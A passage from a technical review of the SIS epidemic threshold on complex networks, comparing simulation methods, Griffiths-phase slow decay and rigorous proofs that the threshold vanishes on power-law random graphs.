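To test the theory, Boguñá and colleagues introduced the lifespan method, which Castellano and Pastor-Satorras later used to compare 1/Λ₁ with 1/μ₁. The threshold is the λ at which the runs that die out before reaching half the nodes last longest on average. At lower λ, infections die out quickly. At higher λ, any infection that survives its first few transmissions soon reaches half the network, so the average includes only very short runs.

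The method gave the expected threshold of 0.2 on Erdős–Rényi graphs with an average degree of 5. On power-law networks, the threshold fell steadily as the network grew, up to 100 million nodes at γ = 3.5 and 10 million at γ = 4. The threshold agreed well with the calculated upper bound. Requiring the infection to reach 95% of the nodes instead of half did not change the trend.

They also examined how many nodes the infection had reached. At the threshold of the whole network, it reached a finite share of the nodes at every network size. At the lower λ where a star of the same size as the largest hub becomes active, the share shrank towards zero as the networks grew. The measured threshold is therefore where the infection spreads beyond the largest hub.

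### Why quasi-stationary simulations misread the threshold

Most earlier estimates, including those used above to test the pair theory, came from quasi-stationary simulations, which return to a stored earlier state whenever the infection dies out. These estimates place the threshold at the infection rate where fluctuations in the number of infected nodes peak. The fluctuations have one clear peak when γ < 3 but can have several when γ > 3.

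The two transitions already mentioned for γ = 3.5 are such peaks. Ferreira and colleagues attributed the peak at lower λ, which appeared only on their largest networks, to the largest hub and expected it to determine the threshold of very large networks. They attributed the other peak to the most densely connected part of the network and expected it to stay at a positive λ.

Mata and Ferreira (2014), in *Multiple transitions of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic model on complex networks*, applied both methods to the same networks of up to 100 million nodes. Survival time became very long at the higher-λ peak, which moved towards λ = 0 as the networks grew. Between the two peaks, the infection typically lasted less than 100 units of time. The peak at lower λ therefore marks a brief flare-up around one hub, which looks permanent only because the simulation keeps restarting it.

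Even more peaks appeared when Mata and Ferreira let the largest degree vary freely. These peaks come from gaps between the degrees of the largest hubs, which become active at different values of λ. In one network of 30 million nodes, immunizing the three largest hubs removed two peaks. According to *Griffiths effects of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic model on random power-law networks* (2015), averaging over many networks also hides most of these peaks, leaving only two.

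The way a simulation restarts the infection can also affect its results. *Sampling methods for the quasistationary regime of epidemic processes* (Sander, Costa and Ferreira, 2016) compared three rules: continuing from a stored state, returning to the state just before extinction, and reinfecting the largest hub. All three gave the same threshold, but the second failed to detect activity concentrated around the largest hub because it restarts from whichever node recovered last.

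Mata and Ferreira reject the claim that quasi-stationary simulations are unreliable, since the same runs also provide the survival time, which is the inverse of the probability that exactly one node is infected. They are right, because the error comes from taking the threshold from the wrong peak, and the survival time identifies the correct one.

They also argue that the lifespan method can mistake local persistence for a wide epidemic. For example, they used a single link to join a large random network, in which every node has degree 4, to a much smaller one, in which every node has degree 6. The lifespan method gave a threshold of 0.20, which is enough to sustain infection only in the small part. The large part needs 0.31. On power-law networks with γ = 3.5, they found that the share of nodes infected at one time, measured slightly above the lifespan threshold, fell with network size as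 N^(−0.8). They concluded that a wide epidemic probably has a positive threshold, close to the heterogeneous mean-field value.

The example shows that survival time and infected share can have different thresholds. The usual SIS threshold concerns survival, so the example does not challenge the result that it vanishes. The falling share is also weak evidence for a positive threshold in infected share. Mathematicians have proved that the share in an infinite network is positive at every λ and scales as λ^(2γ−3), apart from logarithmic factors. At γ = 3.5 this is λ⁴, or one node in 10,000 at λ = 0.1 if the constant is about one. In simulations on networks of feasible size, such a small share would be hard to distinguish from one that falls to zero.

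### Why the simulated threshold falls so slowly

The simulated thresholds went to zero more slowly than 1/√k_max, which neither quenched mean-field theory nor the proofs explained. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2019), in *Cumulative Merging Percolation and the epidemic transition of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model*, traced the difference to network size. They count a hub as active if its degree is at least

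k_a = (a/λ²) ln(1/λ),

where theory does not settle whether a is 1 or 4. At λ = 0.1, k_a is about 230 or 920. An active hub with k links can reach other hubs up to k/k_a links away. Two hubs merge into a group if each is within the other's reach, and the group's reach is the sum of theirs. It may then merge with hubs that neither could reach alone.

For γ above 3, this process has two stages. On networks small enough to simulate, the groups form around the few active hubs that are direct neighbours, and the threshold falls roughly as k_max^(−1/(2(γ−2))). In the second stage, which begins only well above a billion nodes, isolated hubs merge over long distances and the threshold falls as ln(k_max)/√k_max, as mathematicians had proved.

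At γ = 3.5, the largest degree rises from 79 in networks of 10,000 nodes to 4,633 in networks of 100 million. The first-stage formula predicts that this lowers the threshold by a factor of about 4, while 1/√k_max would give a factor of nearly 8. With logarithmic corrections, the prediction agrees with the thresholds from the lifespan method at both γ = 3.5 and γ = 4.

The theory assumes that the SIS threshold is exactly where a merged group first covers a finite share of the network, but the rigorous result is only that the threshold cannot be lower. No simulation has reached the second stage, so the evidence for merging between isolated hubs comes from calculation and proof.

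### Small changes to the transmission rule

Hubs can keep reinfecting each other only if the time an infection survives around a hub grows quickly with the hub's degree. Ferreira, Sander and Pastor-Satorras (2015), in *Collective versus hub activation of epidemic phases on networks*, turned this into a general criterion. If the infection around a hub lasts much longer than it takes to infect another hub, the threshold vanishes. Otherwise, the infection can persist only when the whole network sustains it, and the threshold is positive for γ above 3.

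They applied the criterion to a model in which large hubs transmit less along each link. The rate between nodes of degrees k and k′ is λ/(kk′)^θ, so θ = 0 is ordinary SIS. The lifetime of the infection around a hub is then exponential in k^(1−2θ). As k increases, the lifetime grows without limit if θ < 1/2 but stays finite if θ > 1/2. Simulations at γ = 3.5 showed a vanishing threshold for θ < 1/2 and a positive one for θ > 1/2, as predicted.

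Cota, Mata and Ferreira (2018), in *Robustness and fragility of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic models on complex networks*, made smaller changes. In one variant, a susceptible node becomes infected at rate λ whether it has one infected neighbour or many. In the other, an infected node transmits to all its susceptible neighbours at once, at rate λ. Recovery is unchanged, and the variants have the same thresholds as ordinary SIS in both mean-field theories.

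In simulations at γ = 3.5, however, both variants had a positive threshold close to the heterogeneous mean-field value, while the threshold of ordinary SIS kept falling as the networks grew. These results contradict the 2010 conjecture that the threshold is zero in every model that can sustain an infection indefinitely on an infinite network, as both variants can.

The difference comes from how long the infection survives on a star graph. In ordinary SIS, its lifetime grows exponentially with the number of leaves, but in both variants it grew only about as fast as the logarithm of that number. Under the first rule, a hub with 300 infected neighbours is no more likely to catch the infection at a given moment than a hub with one. Under the second, a hub at λ = 0.1 recovers before transmitting in ten out of eleven infections, regardless of its degree. The average number of transmissions is the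 same as in ordinary SIS, so mean-field theory does not distinguish the models.

Cota and colleagues conclude that activation by hubs may be specific to SIS rather than a general feature of epidemics. Their evidence for positive thresholds comes from simulations and the 2015 criterion. That criterion is not fully reliable, because it also predicted a positive threshold for waning immunity, which He and colleagues later disproved. Lifetimes in the two variants grow even more slowly with degree than under waning immunity, so the predicted positive thresholds may still be correct for these variants, but this would need a separate proof.

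For γ below 3, the choice of rule matters much less. At γ = 2.25, the two variants and ordinary SIS had almost the same vanishing threshold. At γ = 2.7, all three thresholds still vanished, although the infection first took hold in the densest core in the variants and around the hubs in ordinary SIS. Many real networks have exponents in this range, where the threshold can be low even if hubs cannot sustain an infection alone.

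## Simulations near the threshold: Griffiths phases and slow decay

When λ is below the threshold, the infected share of a uniform network falls exponentially. On an uneven network it can fall much more slowly, because a few parts keep the infection going long after it has disappeared elsewhere. In a simulation of limited length, this slow decline can look like persistence, which makes the estimated threshold too low.

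### Rare regions

A rare region is part of a network that is locally above the threshold while the network as a whole is below it. It may be a hub with its neighbours or an unusually dense cluster. Infection in the region eventually dies out because the region is finite, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the region's size.

A Griffiths phase is a range of infection rates in which rare regions make the infected share decay more slowly than exponentially. It is named after the physicist Robert Griffiths, who described a related effect in a model of a disordered magnet in 1969. According to *Contact process with simultaneous spatial and temporal disorder* (2022), the phase lies just below the threshold. At still lower infection rates, no region is locally active, and the decay is exponential.

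### Logarithmic decay around hubs

In *Epidemic Threshold of Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Complex Networks*, Lee, Shim and Noh treat each hub and its neighbours as a separate rare region. A hub can sustain infection if its degree k exceeds about 1/λ², and it then has about λk infected neighbours. The share of nodes with degree k is proportional to k^(−γ). If the infection around such a hub lasts for a time τ(k), the infected share at time t is

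ρ(t) ∝ ∫ λk · k^(−γ) · e^(−t/τ(k)) dk,

where the integral starts at k = 1/λ². The lifetime τ(k) grows as e^(aλ²k), for some constant a. The last factor in the integral is therefore almost 0 for hubs whose lifetime is much shorter than t and almost 1 for hubs whose lifetime is much longer. The change occurs where the lifetime equals t, at degree

k_t = ln t / (aλ²).

Only hubs with more than k_t links still contribute, which leaves

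ρ(t) ∝ ∫ k^(1−γ) dk ∝ k_t^(−(γ−2)) ∝ (ln t)^(−(γ−2)),

with the integral now starting at k_t. Lee and colleagues put λk in the exponent of the lifetime instead of λ²k, but this changes only the constant. The argument does not apply to SIR, where hubs have no such lifetimes.

Lee and colleagues tested the formula on the (3,3)-flower, the artificial network from the previous section, at λ = 0.56, below its threshold of about 0.65. The network had about 1.3 million nodes, and every degree was a power of two. The infected share fell in steps, staying level for a while and then dropping as the hubs of one degree lost the infection. The fitted lifetimes of the infection are about 270 time units on hubs with 32 links and 91,000 on hubs with 64. If a simulation stopped at t = 10,000, it would end on a level stretch and the infection would appear persistent.

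The formula requires that hubs do not reinfect each other. This holds on the flower below its threshold, but distant hubs do reinfect each other on large random power-law networks, as *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* argued in reply. Logarithmic decay therefore cannot describe SIS on those networks in the limit of infinite size.

### Power-law decay from exponentially rare regions

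Large hubs are fairly common, because their number falls only as a power of their degree. Suppose instead that the share of nodes in regions of size s falls as e^(−cs), while the lifetime of a region grows as e^(bs). The regions still active at time t are those larger than ln t / b, and their share of the network is

e^(−c ln t / b) = t^(−c/b).

The infected share now falls as a power of t rather than of ln t. Since lifetimes grow with λ, so does b, and the exponent c/b changes continuously across the Griffiths phase. The table compares three examples:

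| Rare regions | Infected share | Decrease from t = 100 to 10,000 | Decrease from t = 100 to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | e^(−0.01t) | 10^43-fold | Complete |
| Exponentially rare, c/b = 0.5 | t^(−0.5) | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Hubs, γ = 3.5 | (ln t)^(−1.5) | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |

Muñoz, Juhász and colleagues (2010), in *Griffiths phases on complex networks*, observed both kinds of slow decay. They simulated the contact process on Erdős–Rényi graphs with an average degree of 3 and up to 10 million nodes. They used the physicists' version of the process, in which λ is a node's total transmission rate, not the rate along one link. A random fraction q of the nodes could catch the infection but not transmit it.

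When q exceeds 2/3, the transmitting nodes form only finite clusters, and infection cannot persist at any λ. At q = 0.9, the number of clusters falls exponentially with their size, at a rate c ≈ 0.5. For λ above about 4.5, the infected share decayed as a power of t, with an exponent that depended on λ. At exactly q = 2/3, the share of nodes in clusters of size s falls only as s^(−3/2). The same reasoning as for hubs predicts a decay of (ln t)^(−1/2), which the simulations confirmed. For q below 2/3, there was an ordinary threshold and no power-law range.

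Muñoz and colleagues also found a Griffiths phase when every node had the same infection rate. They used a ring with added long-range links, whose probability fell as the inverse square of the distance, and saw power-law decay for λ between 2.65 and 2.81. The phase disappeared when long-range links were more common. Random networks whose nodes had one of two very different degrees also showed only exponential decay.

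They conjectured that a Griffiths phase requires a network of finite dimension, in which the number of nodes within l steps grows as a power of l. Distances in such "large worlds" grow as a power of N. In a small world, the number of nodes within l steps grows exponentially, so a large region has many links to the outside. Local differences average out, and the infection spreads beyond the region before the region can behave independently of the rest of the network. In a longer study, *Rare region effects in the contact process on networks*, Juhász, Ódor and colleagues (2011) reported the same two sources of Griffiths phases, unequal nodes and uneven links.

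### Spectral predictions for SIS

Ódor (2013), in *Spectral analysis and slow spreading dynamics on complex networks*, simulated SIS on Erdős–Rényi graphs of a million nodes. At an average degree of 0.3, too low for a giant connected component, the infected share fell as a power of time. The exponent dropped from 1.34 at λ = 4 to 0.43 at λ = 20. At an average degree of 1, where a giant component first appears, he found an ordinary transition at λ ≈ 1.09.

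He also found power laws on preferential-attachment trees after deleting 20% of their links. The curves hardly differed between 100,000 and a million nodes, as expected in a Griffiths phase. But deleting any link cuts a tree in two, so these networks consisted of separate pieces averaging about five nodes. The leading eigenvector was localized on both kinds of fragmented network, and Ódor took this as a sign of rare regions.

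Ódor (2014), in *Localization transition, Lifschitz tails and rare-region effects in network models*, tried to predict the decay from the Laplacian matrix, which has each node's degree on the diagonal and −1 for each link. In his approximation, the part of the infection belonging to a Laplacian eigenvalue Λ decays as e^(−λΛt). If the density of eigenvalues near zero grows as Λ^x, these parts add up to a power law in t. On random networks of 100,000 nodes, the density of the lowest eigenvalues fitted Λ^x at γ = 4 but not at γ = 2.5.

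This is weak evidence for a Griffiths phase. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue at γ = 4 was about 2, so the approximation predicts a decay at least as fast as e^(−2λt). The power law appears only after subtracting that eigenvalue, and the subtraction is justified only if the eigenvalue tends to zero as the network grows. The integral also gives an exponent of x + 1, not λ(x + 1) as Ódor writes, so it cannot produce exponents that vary with λ. Ódor notes that the fits at different γ differ little, which casts doubt on the method. He expected slow decay on these networks only for a limited time, before the infection settles at a steady level, because the SIS threshold tends to zero.

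### Averages over random power-law networks

Cota, Ferreira and Ódor tested this directly in *Griffiths effects of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic model on random power-law networks*. They started SIS with every node infected and averaged the infected share over as many as 500 networks of 10 million nodes at γ = 3.5, and 4,000 networks of 100,000 nodes at γ = 2.7. The minimum degree was 3.

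When the largest degree could vary freely, the average at γ = 3.5 followed (ln t)^(−1.5), as the hub formula predicts. At γ = 2.7 the decay was also logarithmic, but its exponent varied with λ and did not match the formula. When a cap prevented exceptionally large hubs, the average decayed as a power of t, and at γ = 3.5 the exponent fell from 0.70 to 0.17 as λ rose from 0.088 to 0.095.

The slow decay in these curves resembles a Griffiths phase, but it came from averaging over networks with different thresholds. With identical settings, the infection died out quickly on some networks and held a steady level for a long time on others. The averaging also explains why a formula for independent hubs worked so well, since many of the active hubs were in different networks and could not reinfect each other.

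The power laws under the cap have a similar explanation. Suppose the thresholds of individual networks follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an infection whose rate λ is x above its network's threshold lasts about e^(Ax²). To survive until time t, it needs x² of at least ln t / A. If λ is near the average threshold, the share of networks with thresholds low enough for this is about e^(−ln t/(2Aσ²)), or t^(−1/(2Aσ²)). Whole networks with low thresholds thus play the role of rare regions. Cota, Ferreira and Ódor assumed the normal distribution and the form of the lifetime because both were consistent with their simulations, but did not derive them.

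The slow regime did not survive at a fixed infection rate as N grew. At γ = 3.5 and λ = 0.088, with the cap in place, the results were:

| Nodes | Infected share over time |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Exponential decay |
| 10 million | Power-law decay |
| 100 million | Steady level |

The threshold had fallen from about 0.12 in the smallest of these networks to 0.075 in the largest, passing λ = 0.088. The range of λ with slow decay also narrowed and moved towards zero. However, the upper end of this range fell only as N^(−0.09), so halving it takes about 2,200 times as many nodes. Slow decay can therefore matter on real networks even though it disappears as N goes to infinity.

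### Separating slow decay from persistence

When the decay is logarithmic, following the infected share for longer does little to distinguish slow decay from persistence. A better test is to keep λ fixed and increase N, following each network separately. In a Griffiths phase, the power-law decay keeps the same exponent and lasts longer as N increases. If the infection persists, the share levels off at the same value in larger networks.

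An infected share that falls slowly with N is harder to interpret. *Reply to Lee et al. comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold"* (2014) examined whether the share at γ = 4 shrinks as (ln N)^(−2), as it would if the only active nodes were those with more than ln N links and their neighbours. It concluded that the infection was truly endemic. But between 10,000 and 100 million nodes, a share shrinking at that rate would fall only to a quarter of its initial value, so the test needs a very wide range of sizes. The lifespan method from the previous section is a separate check, because an infection confined to a few rare regions cannot reach half the nodes.

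Fluctuations in the infected share are a less reliable sign of the threshold. Moraes and Ferreira (2024), in *Strong localization blurs the criticality of time series for spreading phenomena*, looked for a statistical signature of the threshold in these fluctuations over time. They found it easily at γ = 2.25, but at γ = 2.75 it was barely visible even with 100 million nodes. When rare regions strongly localized the infection, the signature was absent at the threshold. The method gave no false positives, but it can miss a threshold, so a negative result does not show that λ is far from the threshold.

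### Modular networks

Loosely connected modules can act as rare regions within a single network. Cota, Ódor and Ferreira (2018), in *Griffiths phases in infinite-dimensional, non-hierarchical modular networks*, built networks from modules of 1,000 nodes, each with about five links to other modules. Degrees within each module ranged from 3 to 58 and followed a power law with γ = 2.7. The fixed maximum degree kept the SIS threshold positive, so the result does not apply to power-law networks whose hubs grow with N.

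For λ between 0.089 and about 0.12, the infected share fell as a power of time on individual networks. The exponents did not change as the networks grew from 1,000 modules (one million nodes) to 30,000 modules (30 million nodes). Distances in these networks grow only as log N, so the result contradicts the conjecture that a Griffiths phase requires finite dimension. The few links between modules end at random nodes and seldom join two highly active areas. Each module therefore loses its infection almost independently, and random differences between modules produce a wide range of lifetimes. There was no Griffiths phase when all nodes had the same degree and recovery rate.

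Modules of fixed size have bounded lifetimes, so the power law must eventually end even in an infinite network. Cota and colleagues addressed this by letting module sizes vary, with the share of modules of size S falling as S^(−4). The largest module then grows with the network, and they still found a Griffiths phase for λ between 0.095 and 0.115. When the share fell as S^(−2.5) instead, the Griffiths phase disappeared because a single module could contain a large part of the network and determine the outcome.

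Gutjahr, Hövel and Viol (2021), in *Controlling extended criticality via modular connectivity*, varied the number of links between modules. To find the upper limit of the Griffiths phase, they raised λ until the infected share levelled off. They did not use the peak in fluctuations because fluctuations were large throughout the phase. For the lower limit, about 0.10, they used the threshold of a network without modules but with the same total size and degree distribution. Adding links between modules lowered the upper limit and left the lower one unchanged, so the Griffiths phase narrowed. Beyond about 100 links per module, the decay resembled that of a network without modules.

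Modules nested inside larger modules separate rare regions even further. *Griffiths phases and the stretching of criticality in brain networks* (2013) reports Griffiths phases on these hierarchical networks and on maps of the human brain and the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. But a map of one brain has a fixed size, so researchers cannot check whether the slow regime survives as N grows. Li (2016), in *The Griffiths Phase on Hierarchical Modular Networks with Small-world Edges*, found that the appearance of the Griffiths phase depends on an exponential decrease in the probability of links between modules from one level of the hierarchy to the next.

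### Slow decay from other causes

Power-law decay alone does not prove a Griffiths phase. *Slow activity decay in excitable models with discontinuous phase transitions* (2026) studies a contact process with a threshold condition on activation that prevents active regions from influencing each other. Activity again decays as a power of t, but the exponent is always above 1/2 in the stable slow-decay phase, whereas it can be arbitrarily close to zero in a Griffiths phase. *The Synergistic Route to Stretched Criticality* (2026) obtains similar slow decay from two spreading mechanisms that reinforce each other. To attribute slow decay to rare regions, researchers therefore also need to measure how long the infection lasts in individual regions, as Cota and colleagues did for their modules.

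## Proofs that the SIS threshold is zero on power-law random graphs

Proofs remove the risk of mistaking slow decay for persistence. In *On the Spread of Viruses on the Internet*, Berger, Borgs and colleagues (2005) gave the first proof that the SIS threshold is zero, for preferential-attachment graphs with γ of 3 or more. They showed that for any λ > 0, an infection starting at a random node of a large enough graph has a positive probability of surviving for a time exponential in the largest degree. They had in mind a computer virus that antivirus software removes at each scan without preventing reinfection.

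At γ = 3, they could also compare SIS with percolation, the counterpart of SIR. For small λ, the average probability that an SIS infection survives is a power of λ. The share of nodes in the largest percolation cluster is far smaller, at most about e^(−c/λ) for some constant c.

In 2009, Chatterjee and Durrett proved a stronger result for the configuration model. Suppose that γ is above 3, every node has at least three links and all N nodes start infected. Then for every λ > 0 there is a positive share p(λ) such that, for any δ > 0, the infected share stays above p(λ) until time

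e^(N^(1−δ))

with a probability that tends to 1 as N grows. The minimum of three links ensures that a large network is almost certainly connected and that no two nodes are more than order log N links apart.

### How long a star holds an infection

Both proofs use a lemma about the star graph. If the centre of a star with k leaves is infected and λ²k is large, the infection almost certainly survives for a time exponential in λ²k.

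While the centre of the star is susceptible, no leaf can catch the infection. Each infected leaf recovers at rate 1 and transmits to the centre at rate λ, so the next event reinfects the centre with probability λ/(1 + λ). The star therefore loses 1/λ infected leaves on average before the centre is infected again.

In a star with 10,000 leaves and λ = 0.1, about 900 leaves are infected at any moment. Each time the centre recovers, about ten of them recover before one reinfects it. The infection ends only if all 900 recover before any transmits, which has probability (1/1.1)^900, or about 10^(−37). In a star with k leaves and small λ, about λk leaves are infected, so the probability is roughly (1 + λ)^(−λk), or e^(−λ²k).

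Chatterjee and Durrett's version of the lemma requires λ ≤ 1 and λ²k ≥ 50. A star that starts with λk/4 infected leaves then keeps at least λk/10 infected nodes for a time e^(λ²k/80)/(λk), except with probability at most 7e^(−λ²k/80). The 80 does not matter in a proof that a threshold is zero, but it makes the guaranteed time far too short as an estimate of how long the infection survives. Huang and Durrett (2018), in *The Contact Process on Random Graphs and Galton-Watson Trees*, narrowed the bounds on the survival time's exponent to between about λ²k/2 and λ²k for small λ.

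Jo (2024), in *The Eyring-Kramers Law for the Extinction Time of the Contact Process*, then derived the exact asymptotic form of the mean survival time when λ is fixed and k grows:

C(λ) · k^(−1/(1+2λ)) · ((1 + λ)²/(1 + 2λ))^k,

with an explicit formula for C(λ). For small λ the last factor is close to e^(λ²k), so the exponent is λ²k and not the λ²k/4 of the physicists' estimate. At λ = 0.1, a star with 2,000 leaves holds the infection for about 1.5 million units of time, compared with 190 in that estimate.

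This also changes the earlier comparison between hubs at γ = 3.5. In the network of 10 million nodes, the largest hub has 1,763 links. By Jo's formula, this hub holds the infection for about 230,000 units instead of 110, far longer than the 300 units it needs to infect another hub of the same size.

On an isolated star, however, Huang and Durrett show that if λ = c/√k, the infection lasts only for a time of order log k, no matter how large the constant c is. Survival time therefore does not jump at 1/√k. It is exponential in k only if λ stays fixed as the star grows.

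### From one hub to many

Chatterjee and Durrett count every node with at least N^ε links as a hub, where ε is a small positive number. There are about N^(1−ε(γ−1)) such hubs. A hub with k links is "hot" if at least λk/4 of its neighbours are infected and "lit" if at least λk/10 are. The proof has four steps:

1. By the star lemma, a hot hub stays lit for a time of at least e^(cN^ε), for some constant c.
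2. Any other hub is at most order log N links away. The infection passes along a path of d links with probability of about (λ/(1 + λ))^d. For d of order log N, this is N^(−b) for some b that depends on λ.
3. A lit hub therefore needs about N^b attempts to make another hub hot. Since e^(cN^ε) grows faster than any power of N, it almost certainly succeeds before its own infection ends.
4. The number of lit hubs then behaves like a random walk with a strong upward drift. More than three quarters of the hubs stay lit for a time of order e^(N^(1−γε)), and a small enough ε gives the bound in the theorem.

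The 2013 argument about distant hubs applied the first three steps to a single pair of hubs. The fourth step greatly extends the survival time, because the infection now ends only if many hubs lose it.

These hubs make up a vanishing share of the network, so Chatterjee and Durrett still had to show that a positive share of all nodes is infected. They used duality, a symmetry of SIS under which any chain of transmissions from node x to node y is as likely as the same chain in reverse. Therefore, if all nodes start infected, the probability that x is infected at time t equals the probability that an infection starting at x alone survives to time t.

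It is then enough to show that an infection starting at a random node has a positive chance of reaching the hubs. Once it reaches a node with somewhat more than 1/λ² links, it survives there long enough to spread to a node with more links, and so on until it reaches a hub with N^ε links.

### Survival exponential in the number of nodes

In *Exponential extinction time of the contact process on finite graphs*, Mountford, Mourrat and colleagues (2012) improved the survival time to e^(cN), where c depends on λ. Their result holds for every γ above 2, although they write out the proof only for γ above 3, the harder case. They use nodes with more than M links, where M depends only on λ, instead of hubs whose number of links grows with N. The number of nodes with more than M links is proportional to N.

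They select many of these nodes that are close together and treat each one, with its neighbours, as a single site of a new tree. A site stays infected long enough to infect the next site with high probability, so the infection rate between sites is large even if λ is small. They had already proved that the survival time of SIS on trees of bounded degree is exponential in the number of nodes if the infection rate exceeds the threshold of an infinite line.

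Survival time on such networks cannot grow faster than exponentially in N, as the first section explained, so e^(cN) is of the right order. *Exponential rate for the contact process extinction time* (2018) shows that the mean survival time on any connected network with N nodes and E links is at most e^(N + 2λE).

Hubs matter only when λ is small, because above the threshold of an infinite line, which is at most 2, an infection persists on every large connected network. Schapira and Valesin (2015), in *Extinction time for the contact process on general graphs*, proved that it then survives for longer than e^(N/(log N)^a), for any a > 1. They also found that the survival time, divided by its mean, approaches an exponential distribution, so how long an established infection has already lasted does not affect how much longer it is likely to last.

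### The exponential-tail criterion

As the 2013 argument suggested, a zero threshold does not require a power law. Huang and Durrett's proof also compares how long a hub stays infected with how long it needs to infect another. Let p_k be the share of nodes with about k links, and let κ again be E[k²]/E[k] − 1, the average number of onward links. The nearest such node is about log(1/p_k)/log κ links away. Since infecting a node d links away takes about (1 + 1/λ)^d units of time, the hub stays infected long enough if

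λ²k > log(1/p_k) · log(1 + 1/λ)/log κ.

Under a power law, log(1/p_k) grows only as γ log k, so the left side is larger for large enough k, however small λ is. If p_k instead falls as e^(−ck), both sides grow in proportion to k, and the inequality holds only if λ is large enough.

Huang and Durrett proved that the threshold is zero on random trees whose degree distribution decays more slowly than every exponential. Bhamidi and colleagues proved that it is positive on all other random trees. For random graphs with a giant component and finite E[k²], they also proved that the threshold is positive if E[e^(ck)] is finite for some c > 0, and that otherwise the infection survives for a time exponential in N at every positive λ.

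A proof of extinction must rule out every route between hubs by which the infection might persist. Bhamidi and colleagues therefore analysed a modified process that lasts at least as long as SIS. In this process, the root of a tree cannot recover while any node below it is infected, so the branches evolve independently as long as the root is infected. For small λ, this gave a bound on the mean survival time that does not depend on the depth of the tree.

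The survival proof uses a set of nodes with at least M links each. For any moderately sized group of these nodes, more than twice as many members of the set must lie within R links of the group. If R is small compared with M, an infected group is then likely to double before it dies out. A degree distribution that decays more slowly than every exponential allows R/M to be as small as necessary. Lam and Nguyen (2026) adapted this construction to SIRS in *Supercriticality of epidemics on random networks*.

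The criterion does not determine the value of a positive threshold. A large configuration-model network looks like a random tree around a typical node, and Jahnel, Lüchtrath and Mönch (2025) proved in *Phase transitions for contact processes on sparse random graphs* that the network and the infinite tree have the same threshold. The threshold is the λ above which an infection survives for a time exponential in N on the network and can survive forever on the tree.

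A vanishing threshold need not follow 1/Λ₁, though it does in Huang and Durrett's result for power laws with γ above 3. They counted an infection as persistent if it survives for e^(N^ε), for some ε > 0. Under this definition, the threshold falls as N^(−1/(2(γ−1))), apart from factors that grow or shrink more slowly than any power of N.

If the tail of the degree distribution falls as e^(−√k), the largest degree is about (log N)², so 1/Λ₁ falls as 1/log N. Huang and Durrett proved long survival only for λ slightly above 1/√(log N), and they conjecture that the threshold falls at this rate. With a million nodes and all constants set to 1, 1/log N is 0.07 and 1/√(log N) is 0.27.

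### How many nodes are infected

Mountford, Valesin and Yao (2012), in *Metastable Densities for the Contact Process on Power Law Random Graphs*, calculated the infected share during this long survival. Their formulas hold for small λ, up to constant factors. The examples set those constants to 1:

| Degree exponent | Infected share | Example at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 < γ ≤ 5/2 | λ^(1/(3−γ)) | γ = 2.25: one node in 22 |
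| 5/2 < γ ≤ 3 | λ^(2γ−3) / log(1/λ)^(γ−2) | γ = 2.75: one node in 590 |
| γ > 3 | λ^(2γ−3) / log(1/λ)^(2γ−4) | γ = 4: one node in 2.8 million |

By duality, the infected share equals the probability that an infection from a random node survives. For γ above 3, the likeliest way to survive is to infect a neighbouring hub that can pass the infection on to other hubs. Nodes with more than 1/λ² links are about log(1/λ) links apart, so reaching the next one takes about (1/λ)^(log(1/λ)), or e^(log²(1/λ)), units of time. For e^(λ²k) to exceed this, the hub needs

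k > log²(1/λ)/λ²

links. The probability that a random node has such a neighbour is about k^(−(γ−2)), and it infects that neighbour with probability of about λ. Multiplying the two gives the formula in the last row.

For γ = 4 and λ = 0.1, a hub needs about 530 links. The infected share is 0.1⁵/(log 10)⁴, or about 3.6 × 10^(−7). A network of a billion nodes would have about 360 infected nodes at a time, and a network of a million would have fewer than one. The unknown constant could change these numbers by a factor of ten or more. Halving λ to 0.05 lowers the share by a factor of about 90.

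For γ up to 5/2, the infection does not need to return to hubs to survive. Mountford, Valesin and Yao compared SIS with a process in which each node can be infected only once, and found that both survive with a probability of the same order. Heterogeneous mean-field theory predicts λ^(1/(3−γ)) for γ up to 3. The power of λ is correct up to 5/2, but above that the prediction is too low. At γ = 2.75 it gives one infected node in 10,000, compared with one in 590 in the table.

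Hubs are closer together on preferential-attachment graphs, which raises the infected share. Can (2015), in *Metastability for the contact process on the preferential attachment graph*, found a logarithmic factor of log(1/λ)^(γ−2) in the denominator instead of log(1/λ)^(2γ−4). For γ = 4 and λ = 0.1, the share is about one node in 530,000.

### What the theorems leave open for a given network

The theorems hold for all sufficiently large N but give no bound on how large N must be. Chatterjee and Durrett prove survival for a time e^(N^0.6) at γ = 4 by setting ε = 0.1 and treating every node with at least N^0.1 links as a hub. In a network of a million nodes, N^0.1 is about 4, and at λ = 0.1 a node with four links cannot sustain an infection.

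The constants in the star lemma are similarly unhelpful. At λ = 0.1, the bound on the failure probability, 7e^(−λ²k/80), is below 1 only for hubs with more than about 15,600 links. At γ = 4, the largest hub is typically that large only in networks with more than 100 billion nodes. Jo's formula shows that much smaller hubs sustain infection for a long time, but nobody has put comparably precise constants into the rest of the proof.

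Data from a single network also do not determine which limit applies. Suppose a network of 10,000 nodes has a largest degree of 300. As networks of the same kind grow, the threshold tends to zero if their largest hubs keep growing as the power law predicts, but it stays positive if something limits every node to 300 links.

Chatterjee, Sivakoff and Wascher (2026) point out in *The effects of individual versus community-influenced isolation on SIS epidemic persistence* that some researchers define the threshold by survival from full infection and others by growth from a few cases. Chatterjee and Durrett's theorem assumes that every node starts infected. By duality, an infection that starts at one random node survives with a probability equal to the infected share, which is about one in 2.8 million in the example with γ = 4. A zero threshold therefore does not mean that a typical single case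 is likely to cause a lasting epidemic.

### Cumulative merging and spatial networks

In spatial networks, where links mostly join nearby nodes, hubs can be much farther apart than log N. Extinction then depends on where the hubs are as well as how many there are. Ménard and Singh (2015) developed cumulative merging, a method for grouping hubs, in *Percolation by cumulative merging and phase transition for the contact process*. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras later used this method to explain why simulated thresholds fall slowly.

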